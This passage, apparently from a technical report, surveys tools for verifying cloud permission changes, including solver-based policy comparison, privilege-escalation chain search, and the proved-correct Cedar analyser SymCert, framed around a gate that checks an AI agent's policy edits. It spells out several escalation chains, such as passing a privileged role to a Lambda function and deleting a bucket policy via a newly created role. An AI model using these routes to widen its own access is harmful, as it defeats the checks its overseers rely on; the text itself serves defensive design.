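Internet addresses did not fit the original scheme. A large company may own a block of 16,777,216 addresses (2²⁴), all of which it trusts, but a policy that lists hundreds of such blocks is open to the whole internet. After talking to customers, D'Antoni and colleagues set the limit at 2²⁴ addresses in total. Solvers are poor at counting solutions, so the method groups the addresses instead. In one example, a policy admits Alice from the range `14.0.0.0/7` and Bob from `20.0.0.0/7`, and denies everyone in `14.0.0.0/8`. Those ranges divide the relevant addresses into three groups, and the policy treats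 all the addresses in a group alike. The solver needs to test only one address from each:

```
  (if the policy allows a request from 14.0.0.0 then 2^24 else 0)
+ (if the policy allows a request from 15.0.0.0 then 2^24 else 0)
+ (if the policy allows a request from 20.0.0.0 then 2^25 else 0)
> 2^24
```

The deny makes the first line zero. The other two lines add up to 50,331,648, so the policy is public. Real policies need very few groups. The 700,000 policies that D'Antoni and colleagues tested needed 1.1 groups on average and nine at most.

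### Listing who has access

A check can also work without a written limit by describing the access and letting a person judge it. For changes, this idea goes back at least to Margrave, a tool that Kathi Fisler and colleagues published in 2005. Margrave translated policies in XACML, a standard policy language, into decision diagrams, graphs that lead from the details of a request to the policy's result. It could then compare two versions of a policy and show the requests whose results differed, even if nobody had stated a property to check.

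A later version of Margrave, for firewalls, could list every scenario that matched a query. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is impractical for AWS policies because there are 10¹² possible account numbers alone. The paper's method instead produces a short list of findings, each describing a class of requests.

In their example, a policy allows requests from two private networks, `vpc-a` and `vpc-b`, and also from anyone in organisation `o-2`. It then denies requests from `vpc-b` unless they come from organisation `o-1`. The method starts with the broadest possible finding, "anyone", and keeps a finding only if it covers some allowed request that no narrower finding would cover:

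1. "Anyone" fails this test, because the policy refuses every request that comes from neither named network and neither named organisation. The method splits it into four findings, one for each network and each organisation.
2. "From `vpc-a`" passes, because the policy allows requests from that network whatever the organisation. "In `o-2`" passes too.
3. "From `vpc-b`" and "in `o-1`" both fail. The only combination left that the kept findings do not cover is "from `vpc-b` and in `o-1`", which passes.

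The reviewer reads three findings instead of a policy with an exception inside a deny. The list is sound, meaning every allowed request falls under at least one finding, so a reviewer who accepts each finding has accepted the whole policy. The list can slightly overstate access, since "In `o-2`" also covers requests from `vpc-b`, which the policy denies.

Backes and colleagues tested the method on 165 of the more complicated policies in a random sample of 1,387. For 64 per cent of them, the list contained at most a fifth of the possible findings. All but one took less than 430 milliseconds per finding. IAM Access Analyzer was first built on this method and reruns it whenever a policy changes. The talk abstract *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes this as formal verification in reverse, because the tool discovers the properties and customers then mark the ones they intended.

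Access Analyzer can also preview findings before anyone deploys a policy, which is when a gate needs them. A gate could compare the findings for the old and new versions and show a reviewer only the additions. The findings cover who can reach a resource, but the same method could summarise which files a role can reach. A reviewer would then see `reports/2026/` for Candidate A, `reports/` for B and the whole bucket for C, which is much easier to judge than a single arbitrary file from the solver.

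Language models can also write such summaries. *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (2025) reports promising results from combining the models with symbolic analysis to describe the requests that a policy allows. The models were less reliable at writing policies. Reasoning models produced a policy equivalent to the specification 93.7 per cent of the time, and other models 45.8 per cent. Because a model's summary is not a proof, a gate should use it only to explain the result of a check.

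### Counting the newly allowed requests

Quacky, an open-source tool, can also measure the difference between two policies by counting the solutions of the two comparison formulas (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, *Quacky*, 2022). It turns each formula into an automaton and counts the paths that end in an accepting state. It calculates the number of paths to each state after ten characters, for example, from the numbers after nine, so it never has to list the names.

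Suppose file names can have up to 30 characters, drawn from a set of 67. Candidate A then newly allows about 10³¹ names, B about 10⁴⁰ and C about 10⁵⁵. These counts rank the candidates correctly, but their sizes reflect only the length of the fixed part of each pattern. `reports/` and `payroll/` both have eight characters, so opening the payroll folder would give the same count as opening the reports folder. If a team supplies a list of existing files, Quacky will count only those, but the result then leaves out files added later.

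A real case in Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, shows both the appeal and the weakness of counting. In December 2021 AWS extended the policy that its own support systems use and accidentally included `s3:GetObject`, which reads customers' files. A bot published the change on GitHub, users objected and AWS removed the action. Checking only whether the new policy was more permissive would not have helped, because AWS meant to add permissions. Under one set of assumptions about resource names, Quacky counted these requests:

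| Version of the policy | S3 actions | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With `s3:GetObject` by mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Removing `s3:GetObject` cut the count by a fifth, whereas removing a minor action such as `s3:DescribeJob` would have left it almost unchanged. Eiers and colleagues take this as support for counting. But the corrected policy still allows about 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original, so a gate that limited growth would have rejected both versions or accepted both. `CheckAccessNotGranted`, with `s3:GetObject` listed, would have rejected only the uncorrected version.

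Unlike AWS's checks, Quacky can include constraints, built from the providers' documentation, on which actions apply to which kinds of resource. These should prevent false alarms like the one about listing buckets. On 41 real AWS policies, Quacky took an average of 2.3 seconds for S3 and 30.8 seconds for EC2, AWS's virtual machine service.

### Other providers, and tests in place of proofs

Google Cloud's Policy Simulator replays access attempts from the last 90 days of logs under the current and proposed policies and reports those whose outcome would change. This is a good way to check whether an edit will break something people use, so it serves as a rough lower limit. Like any replay of logs, it is weak as an upper limit. For an equivalent of the report job, it would probably show the same result for all three candidates, which is that the failed reads from January would now succeed.

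Azure's "what-if" operation previews a deployment by listing the resources that it would create, change or delete. That list can include a new role assignment, but not the requests that the assignment would allow. Microsoft's SecGuru tool, which Backes and colleagues cite as related work, uses a solver to compare Azure's rules for network traffic. Azure's permissions should be easier to compare than AWS's because, as Eiers and colleagues describe them, a role is a list of actions minus some exceptions, and it applies to everything below one point in a tree of resources. Quacky can read both Azure and Google Cloud policies. It found that Google's storage roles for creating objects and for viewing them are incomparable, meaning that each allows requests that the other doesn't.

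Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, has a command, `kubectl auth can-i`, that tests one request at a time. It also has a built-in comparison that covers every request. Its role-based rules can allow requests but not deny them, and the server rejects an edit to a role if the new version contains permissions the editor lacks, unless the editor has a special right to grant more than they hold. The editor's permissions are, in effect, the reference policy. This check usefully restricts an agent with few permissions but places almost no limit on one that runs as an administrator.

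Tests with sample requests can still find problems that a proof about a policy misses, because they run against the live system. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes a government website that leaked confidential gun permit data in 2022. Its operators had restricted access to a workbook in Tableau, a data display tool, but not to the sheets inside it. A correct proof that strangers could not open the workbook would not have revealed the leak, but one attempt to open a sheet would have.

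## Access that depends on several policies or several steps

The checks described so far compare one policy document with another, but IAM decides a request by combining every policy that applies to it. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, summarise the order in which AWS combines the policies:

1. If any policy denies the request, IAM refuses it.
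2. The organisation's service control policies must allow it.
3. If the principal and the resource are in the same account, an allow in the resource's policy is enough. If they are in different accounts, the resource's policy must allow the request, and the remaining steps apply too.
4. An identity-based policy must allow it.
5. The permissions boundary must allow it, if the principal has one.
6. The session policy must allow it, if there is one.

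The principal's effective permissions are the requests that get through. The summary leaves out some exceptions, and AWS has since added resource control policies.

If a service control policy blocks the 2026 files, none of the three candidate repairs for the report job will work.

A single-policy comparison can pass a change that adds access. Suppose the team had adopted Candidate C as two policies on the role, one that allows the whole bucket and one that only denies `payroll/*`. If an agent deletes the second policy while tidying up, the solver compares a deny-only policy with an empty one. Neither allows anything on its own, so the solver correctly finds them equivalent, even though the job can now read the payroll files.

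For identity-based policies on the same role, a gate can merge all the statements into one document for before the change and another for after it, then compare the two. Merging doesn't work when the deny is in a bucket's policy, because IAM treats bucket policies and identity-based policies differently. In that case, the gate can compare the deny statements on their own and count any request they no longer cover as an expansion. Permissions boundaries also need separate treatment, because removing one removes a cap on access, even though the loss of its allow statements looks like a narrowing.

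### One request, two accounts

Barnett and colleagues show why the policies must be modeled together. In their example, the role Ace in account 111 requests to read a file in account 222's Photo bucket. Ace's policy may allow the read. The bucket's policy may grant read access to account 111 as a whole, which leaves that account's administrator to decide who gets it.

| Case | Ace's policy allows the read | Bucket's policy allows account 111 | IAM's decision |
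|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | refused |
| B | yes | no | refused |
| C | yes | yes | allowed |

Zelkova's verdicts on the two policies don't match the table's columns, so they can't be combined with the simple "and" that the table seems to show. The formula for the bucket's policy requires the principal to be `111`, but the request comes from `111/Ace`, a different string. Zelkova therefore finds that the bucket's policy does not allow Ace's request in any of the three cases. Joining the verdicts with "and" wrongly refuses Case C, and joining them with "or" wrongly allows Case B. No rule for combining the two verdicts can work, because B and C produce the same pair (yes for Ace's policy, no for the bucket's), but IAM allows C and refuses B.

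The missing fact is whether the bucket trusts Ace's account. Barnett and colleagues built a tool on top of Zelkova, called IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that obtains this fact by evaluating the bucket's policy a second time with the account as the principal:

```
Ace's policy allows 111/Ace
and (bucket's policy allows 111/Ace or bucket's policy allows 111)
and none of these evaluations gives a deny
```

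In Case A, the second evaluation succeeds but the first line fails. In Case B, the first line succeeds but both halves of the bracket fail. In Case C, the first line and the second evaluation both succeed, so the formula is true.

The evaluations share their variables for the action and the resource, so the solver has to find one request that satisfies the whole formula. It cannot combine Ace's permission for one file with the bucket's grant for another. The last line matters because a deny in one policy overrides an allow in another, while the absence of an allow sometimes does not. The account's ability to pass on access also depends on the type of principal. The tool also models the longer chains of delegation in temporary sessions.

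### Testing the combined model

AWS keeps the code of its authorisation engine secret, so outsiders cannot check the model against it. Barnett and colleagues wrote the model in a small language whose lines correspond to lines of the engine's code. They then compared the model, the engine and a plain implementation of the rules in AWS's public documentation. Their roughly 1,500 test cases cover the combinations of policy types and, for each policy, whether it allows the request, denies it or does neither.

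The model and the engine gave the same result in every case. The program based on the documentation missed two edge cases, and AWS changed the documentation as a result. One edge case involved `NotPrincipal`, an element that applies a statement to everyone except those it lists. AWS now warns customers not to combine it with a deny for users or roles that have a permissions boundary.

These tests are good evidence about how the verdicts combine. They don't cover the many ways to write a policy that gives a particular verdict, because Barnett and colleagues rely on Zelkova for that part. If Zelkova translated a condition incorrectly, for example, the error would carry over into the combined model.

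Speed should not be an obstacle for a gate. On a million randomly chosen requests, the median response took 182 milliseconds, and 99 per cent took no more than 349. An Amazon security tool used to merge policies by its own ad hoc rules. It switched to the new model after getting the same answers on 3,819 requests. The new model took about 100 milliseconds longer on average, but it handled types of policy that the old rules did not.

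Amazon already uses the tool to vet proposed changes to service control policies. Such a change can affect every principal in part of an organisation, so an internal program submits the proposed version together with the identity-based policies of the affected principals. The program checks that the change does not permit access that should never exist or block access that applications need. These are the upper and lower limits from the previous section, applied to effective permissions.

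Another Amazon service, which sets up resources in customers' accounts, uses the tool to check beforehand whether a policy will block it. An agent repairing the report job could benefit from the same check. If a service control policy had caused the refusal, the agent would learn before proposing anything that editing the role's policy would not help.

### What customers can use

Barnett and colleagues describe IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer as an internal service and say that solutions for customers are still in development. The closest public product is the internal access analysis that AWS (2025) added to IAM Access Analyzer in June 2025. A customer selects important resources, such as S3 buckets or databases, and the analyser lists every user and role in the organisation that can reach them. The analysis covers identity-based and resource-based policies, both kinds of organisation-wide control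 policy, and permissions boundaries, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. The documentation does not name the engine used.

This analysis covers effective permissions, but it scans only policies already in force, which is too late for a gate. It runs once a day, so it might not report that the job can read `customers/emails.csv` until a day after Candidate C took effect. It also doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. Shevrin and Margalit mention an open-source alternative, IAMSpy, which models AWS's evaluation logic in the solver Z3 and determines whether a given action on a resource is permitted. A team could build a gate on IAMSpy, but would have to test it against AWS's behaviour itself.

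AWS has also begun to apply automated reasoning to the agents themselves. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that AWS released a preview of a service called Greenlight on 1 December 2026. Customers write rules for their agents in plain language. According to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, the service checks those rules for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended. The problem is related, but the rules cover what an agent may do, so a gate would still need a model of the account's IAM policies.

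### Access gained in steps

Effective permissions describe what a principal can do at one moment. Some permissions let their holder gain further permissions, which security researchers call privilege escalation. The simplest example is permission to edit a role's policy. Permission to edit a role's trust policy lets the holder add itself to the principals that can assume the role. `iam:PassRole` lets the holder pass a role to an AWS service, which then acts with that role's permissions.

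Suppose the report job also has to send out its report using a function in Lambda, AWS's service for running small pieces of code. An agent gives the job permission to create functions, to run them and to pass them any role. The account happens to contain a role called `payroll-run`, which can read `payroll/*` and which Lambda may assume. Anyone who controls the job can now read the payroll files in two steps:

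1. Create a function that copies files, and pass it the role `payroll-run`.
2. Run the function.

A comparison of the job's old and new policies correctly finds an expansion. The solver might return a request to create a function, the first step in the chain. But none of the formula's solutions is a request to read a payroll file, because the new policy doesn't let the job's own role read one, so the check for access to `payroll/*` passes. Even a perfect model of effective permissions would give the same result, because the job cannot read payroll until somebody creates the function.

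The reference policy for `reports/*` does stop this edit, because it doesn't allow creating functions. An account where the first link already exists is harder to protect. If the job has had these permissions for years and an agent now lets `payroll-run` read a folder of bank details, the job gains access to that folder too. But the agent's edit and every solution to the comparison would mention only `payroll-run`.

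Shevrin and Margalit give a longer chain, in which the author of the policy had tried to prevent escalation. A role called `dept2/Admin` can manage all roles whose names begin with `dept2/`, except itself. A bucket called `classified` has a policy that lets roles beginning with `dept1/` read its files and denies everyone else. An attacker with the credentials of `dept2/Admin` can still get in:

1. Create a new role whose name begins with `dept2/`.
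2. Give the new role full permissions over S3.
3. Assume the new role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy.
5. Read the files.

The deny on `dept2/Admin` does not prevent this because the attacker never has to change that role. A single-policy comparison would also get the fourth step wrong, which deletes the bucket policy. The old policy allowed some requests and an empty one allows none, so the comparison would classify the deletion as narrowing access, although it removes the last obstacle to reading the files.

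### Tools that search for chains

Shevrin and Margalit find such chains by model checking, which explores the states a system can reach. Their model records the state of the organisation and the attacker's credentials, and each AWS action changes one or the other. The tool uses a solver to check whether the attacker can reach a target in one step, then in two, and so on. Strings would make this slow, so the tool replaces them with true-or-false variables, each recording whether a name matches a particular pattern. In tests on single accounts with five-step chains, the version without strings took less than 40 seconds, while the version that kept them always exceeded the 20-minute limit.

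A security team at a large financial institution tried the tool on about 100 accounts not yet in production. The team asked 141 questions, such as which principals could read the files in a particular bucket, and 99 produced results. Most results had a single step, and some of those involved principals who were supposed to have the access. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. In one case, someone had apparently copied a policy from another account without updating the account numbers, so a deny meant to restrict a role had no effect. An agent that reuses policy text could easily make the same mistake.

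For the other 42 questions, the tool found no chain of up to ten steps. Shevrin and Margalit concluded that those targets were unreachable, but the tool had not proved this because they had left out the part of the algorithm that can rule out chains of every length. "No chain found" from this tool is therefore weaker evidence than "no solution" from Zelkova. However, the tool runs on a file that describes the accounts, so a gate could edit the file to include a proposed change and search for chains before applying the change.

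A search can only find chains made of actions that its model includes. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed the more than 14,000 operations that AWS supports and found five ways in which access can spread:

| How access spreads | Example |
|---|---|
| Requesting it | attaching a policy to oneself |
| Using a delegate | updating a deployment so that one of its functions gets another role |
| Inheriting it | adding a user to a group |
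| Running code | replacing the code of a function that has a role |
| Taking over credentials | creating an access key for another user |

They condensed the relevant operations into 219 templates, of which 149 concern delegates. TAC represents the account as a graph, copies permissions along existing connections until nothing changes, and then looks for new connections that the attacker's permissions make possible. Hu and Khurshid describe the 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed more than 100 million customer records, as a short chain of this kind. In their reconstruction, the attacker controlled a server whose role could assume a second role, and the second role could read the files.

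They compared TAC with three free tools. Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for fixed lists of known patterns, while PMapper follows chains of users and roles. These are the shares of escalations that each tool missed:

| Tool | 500 generated cases | 31 public cases | 2 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

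TAC's perfect score should be discounted somewhat because a language model wrote the 500 cases from AWS's documentation and earlier studies of escalation, and Hu and Khurshid drew their templates from much the same sources. There were only two real cases, but they are more convincing because each contained a chain of at least five steps. Every case contained an escalation, so the test could not measure false alarms on safe accounts. Hu and Khurshid argue that TAC raises no false alarms because it always produces a concrete path, but this is true only if TAC's model includes everything that could block a step on the path.

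A gate may also have incomplete information, for example because part of a chain runs through another company's account. Hu and Khurshid built a second version of TAC for outside auditors, which starts with a partial description and issues queries about the rest. With up to 100 queries, it missed 27 per cent of the escalations in the generated cases.

*Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, by Xu, Guo and colleagues, describes Security Invariants, Amazon's own tool for checking services before launch. Its two-part design would suit a gate. Zelkova determines each connection, such as whether one role can assume another, and a second program searches the resulting graph. In one of the paper's examples, role R1 can assume R2, R2 can assume R3, and R3 can attach policies to R1. Each permission might look reasonable on its own, but together they let R1 give itself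 any permission.

The engineers responsible for the services marked 7 per cent of the tool's findings as not useful. Most of those were real weaknesses that something else already mitigated, and the tool was wrong in only 0.1 per cent of all findings. This is a low rate of false alarms for a tool that can analyse more than 600 million resources in a day. But the figures cover 128 kinds of check, many of them unrelated to escalation, and Xu and colleagues don't estimate how many risks the tool misses.

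### Changes that edit no policy

Several operations in Hu and Khurshid's table leave every policy document unchanged, so a gate that receives only edited policies would never check them.

An agent could get the report job running again by attaching AWS's ready-made policy `AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess` to the role. This policy allows its holder to read every bucket in the account. Attaching it doesn't change its text, so comparing the text before and after shows no difference. As with the deleted deny, the gate needs to merge all the role's policies into one document before the change and another after it, then compare the two. The solver then finds `customers/emails.csv` among the newly allowed files. The same method works when an agent adds a user to a group, provided that the gate includes the group's policies in the second document.

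Attaching a role to a server lets everyone who can log in to the server, or run code on it, use the role's permissions, even though no principal's policies change. Replacing the code of an existing function has a similar effect. To assess such a change, a gate needs a graph like TAC's that shows who controls the server or the function.

Changing a tag can also change who has access. In an earlier example, a policy lets people start and stop a virtual machine only if its `Owner` tag matches their username. If an agent changes the tag from `maria` to `tom`, Tom can start and stop the machine and Maria no longer can. The policy's formula stays the same, because the tag is a variable in it and it already allows Tom's request for any machine tagged `tom`.

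A check can use the tags' current values or assume that tags could have any value. Using current values gives an accurate answer until somebody changes a tag, so the gate must also check every tag change. Assuming any value finds all the access that any tags would permit. That answer stays valid for longer, but it will often include access that nobody has, such as Tom's access to Maria's machine. Either way, the team should treat permission to edit tags as permission to grant access wherever policies rely on tags.

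### Can a right ever leak?

The tools above stop at a fixed depth or analyze a simplified version of the account. Better engineering could remove some of these limits, but Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman established in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that there is also a theoretical obstacle.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled a protection system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell contains the rights that the subject has over the object. Subjects change the table by running commands. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. They proved that no program can correctly determine, for every starting table and set of commands, whether some sequence of those commands can put a particular right into a cell that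 did not contain it.

Their proof builds a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, out of access rights. Each square of the machine's tape is a subject, and the symbol on the square is a right that the subject has over itself. Another right links each square to the next. Commands carry out the machine's steps and create a new subject when it needs more tape. A final command grants the critical right, and so leaks it, exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every machine, whether it halts.

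Restricting the commands can make the question decidable. The 1976 paper gives two such restrictions, and later work by Lipton and Snyder (1977) and by Harrison and Ruzzo (1978) adds others:

| Restriction on the commands | Decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | |
| Each performs only one elementary operation | yes | NP-complete |
| None creates subjects or objects | yes | PSPACE-complete |
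| None removes rights or destroys anything | no | |
| Fixed rules for taking and granting rights (the "take-grant" model) | yes | proportional to the size of the graph |

A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The second restriction does not suit cloud accounts, where a single operation can create a role and set its trust policy. The third rules out the first step of Shevrin and Margalit's chain, in which the attacker creates a role.

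TAC avoids the obstacle by assuming that there are finitely many permissions and that principals only ever gain them. Its largest real case had 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, which allows at most about 709,000 additions of a permission to an entity. TAC finished that case in 40 seconds.

Shevrin and Margalit reject the assumption that access only grows, because an attacker may attach a policy that contains both an allow and a deny, giving up some access to gain more later. Their model is also finite, so the question remains decidable, but the number of possible states grows very quickly with the size of the account.

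Zelkova can still compare two policies because both are fixed and only the request varies, which makes the problem decidable, though slow in the worst cases. When the question is whether access can leak, the policies can also change any number of times, and each change may create new roles that make further changes. Unlike the general model, AWS limits the number of roles and the length of policies, so a program could in principle examine every state that a real account can reach. In practice, there are too many states to examine.

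A gate can avoid the general question by checking one change at a time. Suppose an account starts within its limits, every operation that can alter access must pass through the gate, and the gate accepts an operation only if the account will still be within its limits afterwards. Then no sequence of operations can take the account outside its limits, as long as nothing else changes between each check and its execution. This guarantee fails if even one principal can edit a policy, pass a role or change a tag without going through the gate. In the Lambda example, the report job was such a principal.

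## Checkers that are themselves proved correct

The gate's guarantee also fails if the checker is wrong. When a checker reports that a change adds no access, the team is relying on four things:

- The model of the policy language is right about which requests a policy allows.
- The translation turns that model into the correct formula.
- The solver is right when it finds no solution.
- The engine that decides real requests behaves like the model.

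A bug in a checker can let new access through unnoticed. Tests find many such bugs but try only some of the possible policies. For a newer policy language called Cedar, AWS researchers have proved that the checker's translation of policies into logical formulas is correct for every policy, and a computer has checked the proof.

### A language designed for analysis

Cedar is an open-source language for permissions inside applications, such as who may edit a shared document, while IAM policies still control access to S3 buckets. AWS also uses Cedar to govern what AI agents may do. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains the design.

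Cedar policies either permit or forbid, and they combine the same way as allow and deny statements in IAM. IAM policies mostly compare strings, whereas Cedar policies refer to entities, which are named objects with a type, attributes and parents. For example, a file's parent can be a folder, and that folder's parent can be another folder. The application supplies the entity data with each request.

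Cedar is therefore the richer language in some ways, but its designers left out features that would make it hard to analyse. A policy cannot change anything or use general loops. It can test whether a set contains a value, but it cannot search through all the files in a folder, so each policy examines a limited number of entities.

A schema lists the types of entity, their attributes and the actions that apply to them. Suppose the sales team moves its reports into a document application that uses Cedar, with this schema:

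```
entity Job;
entity Folder in [Folder];
entity File in [Folder] { label?: String };
action read appliesTo { principal: Job, resource: File };
```

Folders can sit inside other folders, and the question mark makes a file's label optional. The schema matters for security because the engine ignores any policy that causes an error. That is dangerous when the policy is a forbid:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
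unless { resource.label == "public" };
```

If a file has no label, looking up the label causes an error. The engine then ignores the forbid policy, and a permit policy can let the request through. Cedar's validator, which checks policies against the schema, rejects the forbid policy until its author adds a test for whether the label exists. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof that no policy the validator accepts will cause a type error, such as a missing attribute.

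### One policy and its formula

In Cedar, the report job's original policy could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Job::"report-job",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"2025"
);
```

The translation handles each combination of principal type, action and resource type separately. This schema has only one combination, a job reading a file, so the test on the action is always true and drops out:

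```
principal = Job "report-job"
and Folder "2025" is in file_ancestors(resource)
```

The function `file_ancestors` returns all the folders that contain a file, directly or through other folders. The formula does not define this function, so the solver can try any function that would make the formula true. A result of "no solution" therefore covers every way of arranging the files. Attributes work the same way.

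The Cedar equivalent of Candidate B replaces `2025` with `reports`. Any file in `reports` but not in `2025` is a solution to "new and not old". "Old and not new" had no solution in IAM, where the folders are part of the file's name. It has one in Cedar, where the solver can put the folder `2025` outside `reports` because neither the policies nor the schema put it inside. The two policies are therefore incomparable, and B would take access away if `2025` were ever outside `reports`.

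To get an answer for the current folder arrangement, a team can add the condition `Folder::"2025" in Folder::"reports"` to the old policy before comparing it with the new one. "Old and not new" should then have no solution, but only if the solver accounts for how folders work.

### Constraints on the hierarchy

Without further constraints, the solver could put a folder inside itself. It could also put a file in `2025` and put `2025` in `reports`, but leave the file out of `reports`. Solutions like these would be false alarms, so the check would not be complete.

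Fixing this with rules about every possible folder, such as "no folder is its own ancestor", would make the problem undecidable, so in practice the solver would sometimes time out or return "unknown".

Cutler and colleagues avoid this by applying the rules only to the entities that the policies can examine, which they call the footprint. In the comparison above, these are the job, the file and the two folders. The constraints for `2025` are:

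```
Folder "2025" is not in folder_ancestors(Folder "2025")

if Folder "2025" is in file_ancestors(resource)
then file_ancestors(resource) includes all of
     folder_ancestors(Folder "2025")
```

With the extra condition in the old policy, the file is in `2025` and `2025` is in `reports`, so the second constraint implies that the file is also in `reports`. The new policy then allows the request, so "old and not new" has no solution.

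These constraints contain no "for every" statements, and the rest of the formula uses only kinds of logic that a solver can always decide, given enough time. According to Cutler and colleagues, no earlier authorisation language had a translation that was sound, complete and decidable. However, their proof was on paper, and they had no method for turning the solver's answer back into valid Cedar data.

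### SymCert

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) provides that method and a proof that a computer can check. SymCert is written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every proof, so according to Lean's website, it is the only one of the proof tools that users need to trust.

SymCert runs a check in five steps:

1. The symbolic compiler translates each policy into a formula.
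2. The symbolic authoriser combines the formulas using the rule for permit and forbid.
3. The hierarchy enforcer adds the constraints for the footprint.
4. An ordinary solver looks for a solution.
5. If there is one, the extractor turns it into a concrete request and a finite set of entities.

Torlak first tried to prove the compiler correct in one piece, using another verification language, Dafny. That took about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar, and the proof broke easily. The Lean proof instead rests on two simpler properties. The first, reducibility, is that if a request has no unknowns, the compiler's output is simply Cedar's own result. The second, interpretability, is that filling in the unknowns after compiling gives the same result as filling them in before. Together they connect any solution to Cedar's behaviour:

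```
the formula, with the solver's values filled in
  = the result of compiling with those values already in place
  = Cedar's own result for that request and data
```

Joining the two properties takes four lines of Lean. Most of the work was proving both properties for each of the 42 operators a formula can contain.

The extractor has to deal with a mismatch. A real application has finitely many files and folders, but the solver's functions give an answer for every name that could exist. For Candidate B, the solver might return this solution to "new and not old":

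```
resource                   = File "layoffs.csv"
file_ancestors(any file)     = { reports, company }
folder_ancestors(any folder) = { company }
```

The solution satisfies all the constraints, because `company` is not in the footprint. But it puts `company` inside itself, which Cedar does not allow. Torlak's own example, about courses on a learning platform, has the same flaw.

The extractor repairs the solution by keeping the ancestors of the footprint entities and removing those of every other entity. `layoffs.csv` is still in `reports` and `company`, `reports` is still in `company`, and `company` is no longer in anything. The policies' results do not change, because evaluating the policies never involves the ancestors of `company`. The extractor then collects every entity that appears in the policies, the request or the repaired solution, and discards the rest. The reviewer gets a small,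 valid example with one job, one file and three folders.

SymCert's `verifyImplies` analysis tests for new access. According to the documentation of Cedar's proofs, if it finds no solution, the second set of policies allows every request that the first set allows. If it finds one, then for some valid request and data, the first set allows the request and the second denies it.

### Results

Torlak used SymCert to build five analyses for an AWS service. They test whether a set of policies denies everything, allows everything, allows no more than another set, allows exactly the same as another set, or allows none of the requests another set allows. Writing all five took less than an hour and 39 lines of code. Proving them sound and complete took another seven hours and 512 lines. SymCert itself had taken 663 hours to build, 505 of them spent on proofs.

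A language that keeps changing needs proofs that are easy to update. Cedar has gained three major features since the first version of SymCert. Extending the proofs took a few minutes for one feature and four days for another. A developer new to Lean extended them for the third in eight days.

Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The largest application, with 15 policies, took 448 queries and seven seconds in all. In three of the eight, the tool found possible authoring mistakes, all policies that were redundant or that another policy made pointless. These applications are small, so the times are only weak evidence of how long the analysis would take with thousands of policies. But a gate usually needs only a few queries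 per change, and at these speeds it could run them while the agent waits.

### What remains to be trusted

The theorems assume that the solver is correct. Random testing has uncovered hundreds of bugs in Z3 and CVC5, and although developers have fixed them, others may remain. Some solvers can output a proof that no solution exists for a separate program to check, but SymCert accepts the answer without such a check. Its 566 lines of code for calling the solver have not been proved correct either.

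The theorems also assume that the data is valid, with no cycles and no references to missing entities. Torlak notes that almost any interesting property can fail without this assumption. Suppose a policy forbids reading anything in the folder `payroll`, and a faulty application leaves the requested file out of the data it sends. Cedar treats the file as outside `payroll`, so the forbid doesn't apply. The proof about the policies is still correct, but it doesn't cover that request.

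Finally, the proofs cover programs written in Lean, while production systems run programs written in Rust. AWS's developers rewrote SymCert in Rust for their service and test it every day against the Lean version. A team can avoid relying on an unproved rewrite by running the Lean version itself. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced the open-source release of the Lean version, along with a command-line tool that compares two sets of policies and gives the same four verdicts as Zelkova. AWS presents the tool as a reference implementation, so a team would have to build its own gate around it.

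The proof alone does not support the announcement's further claim that results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production", because the engine that decides real requests is also a Rust program.

Disselkoen and colleagues describe testing that engine with a program that generates a random schema, then data that fits it, then policies and requests that refer to the data. The program gives the same input to the Lean model and the Rust engine, and any disagreement reveals a bug in one of them. Each test runs for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs. According to Lean's website, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

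By 2024, work on the proofs had exposed four bugs and random testing another 21. In one case, the Rust code accepted internet addresses with numbers in base eight and the model did not, so the team replaced the package that read them. But Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that random testing missed. One was in the Rust version of `in`, which checks whether a file is in a folder. The tests never generated an input that triggered it. Until the developers fixed it, a correct proof about `Folder::"2025"` might not have held for the running engine.

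The quality of the tests therefore depends on the program that generates them. In a typical run of one generator, more than a third of the conditions were simply "true" or "false", which test very little. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, report that the original generator took about six months to draft and has needed constant maintenance since. They derived a new one automatically from a formal description of valid policies. They also proved, for example, that at least 27 per cent of the schemas it generates allow more than one combination of principal type, action and resource type, provided its settings make such schemas possible. Such guarantees make the tests less likely to neglect part of the language, but they don't prove that the engine matches the model.

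### How IAM compares

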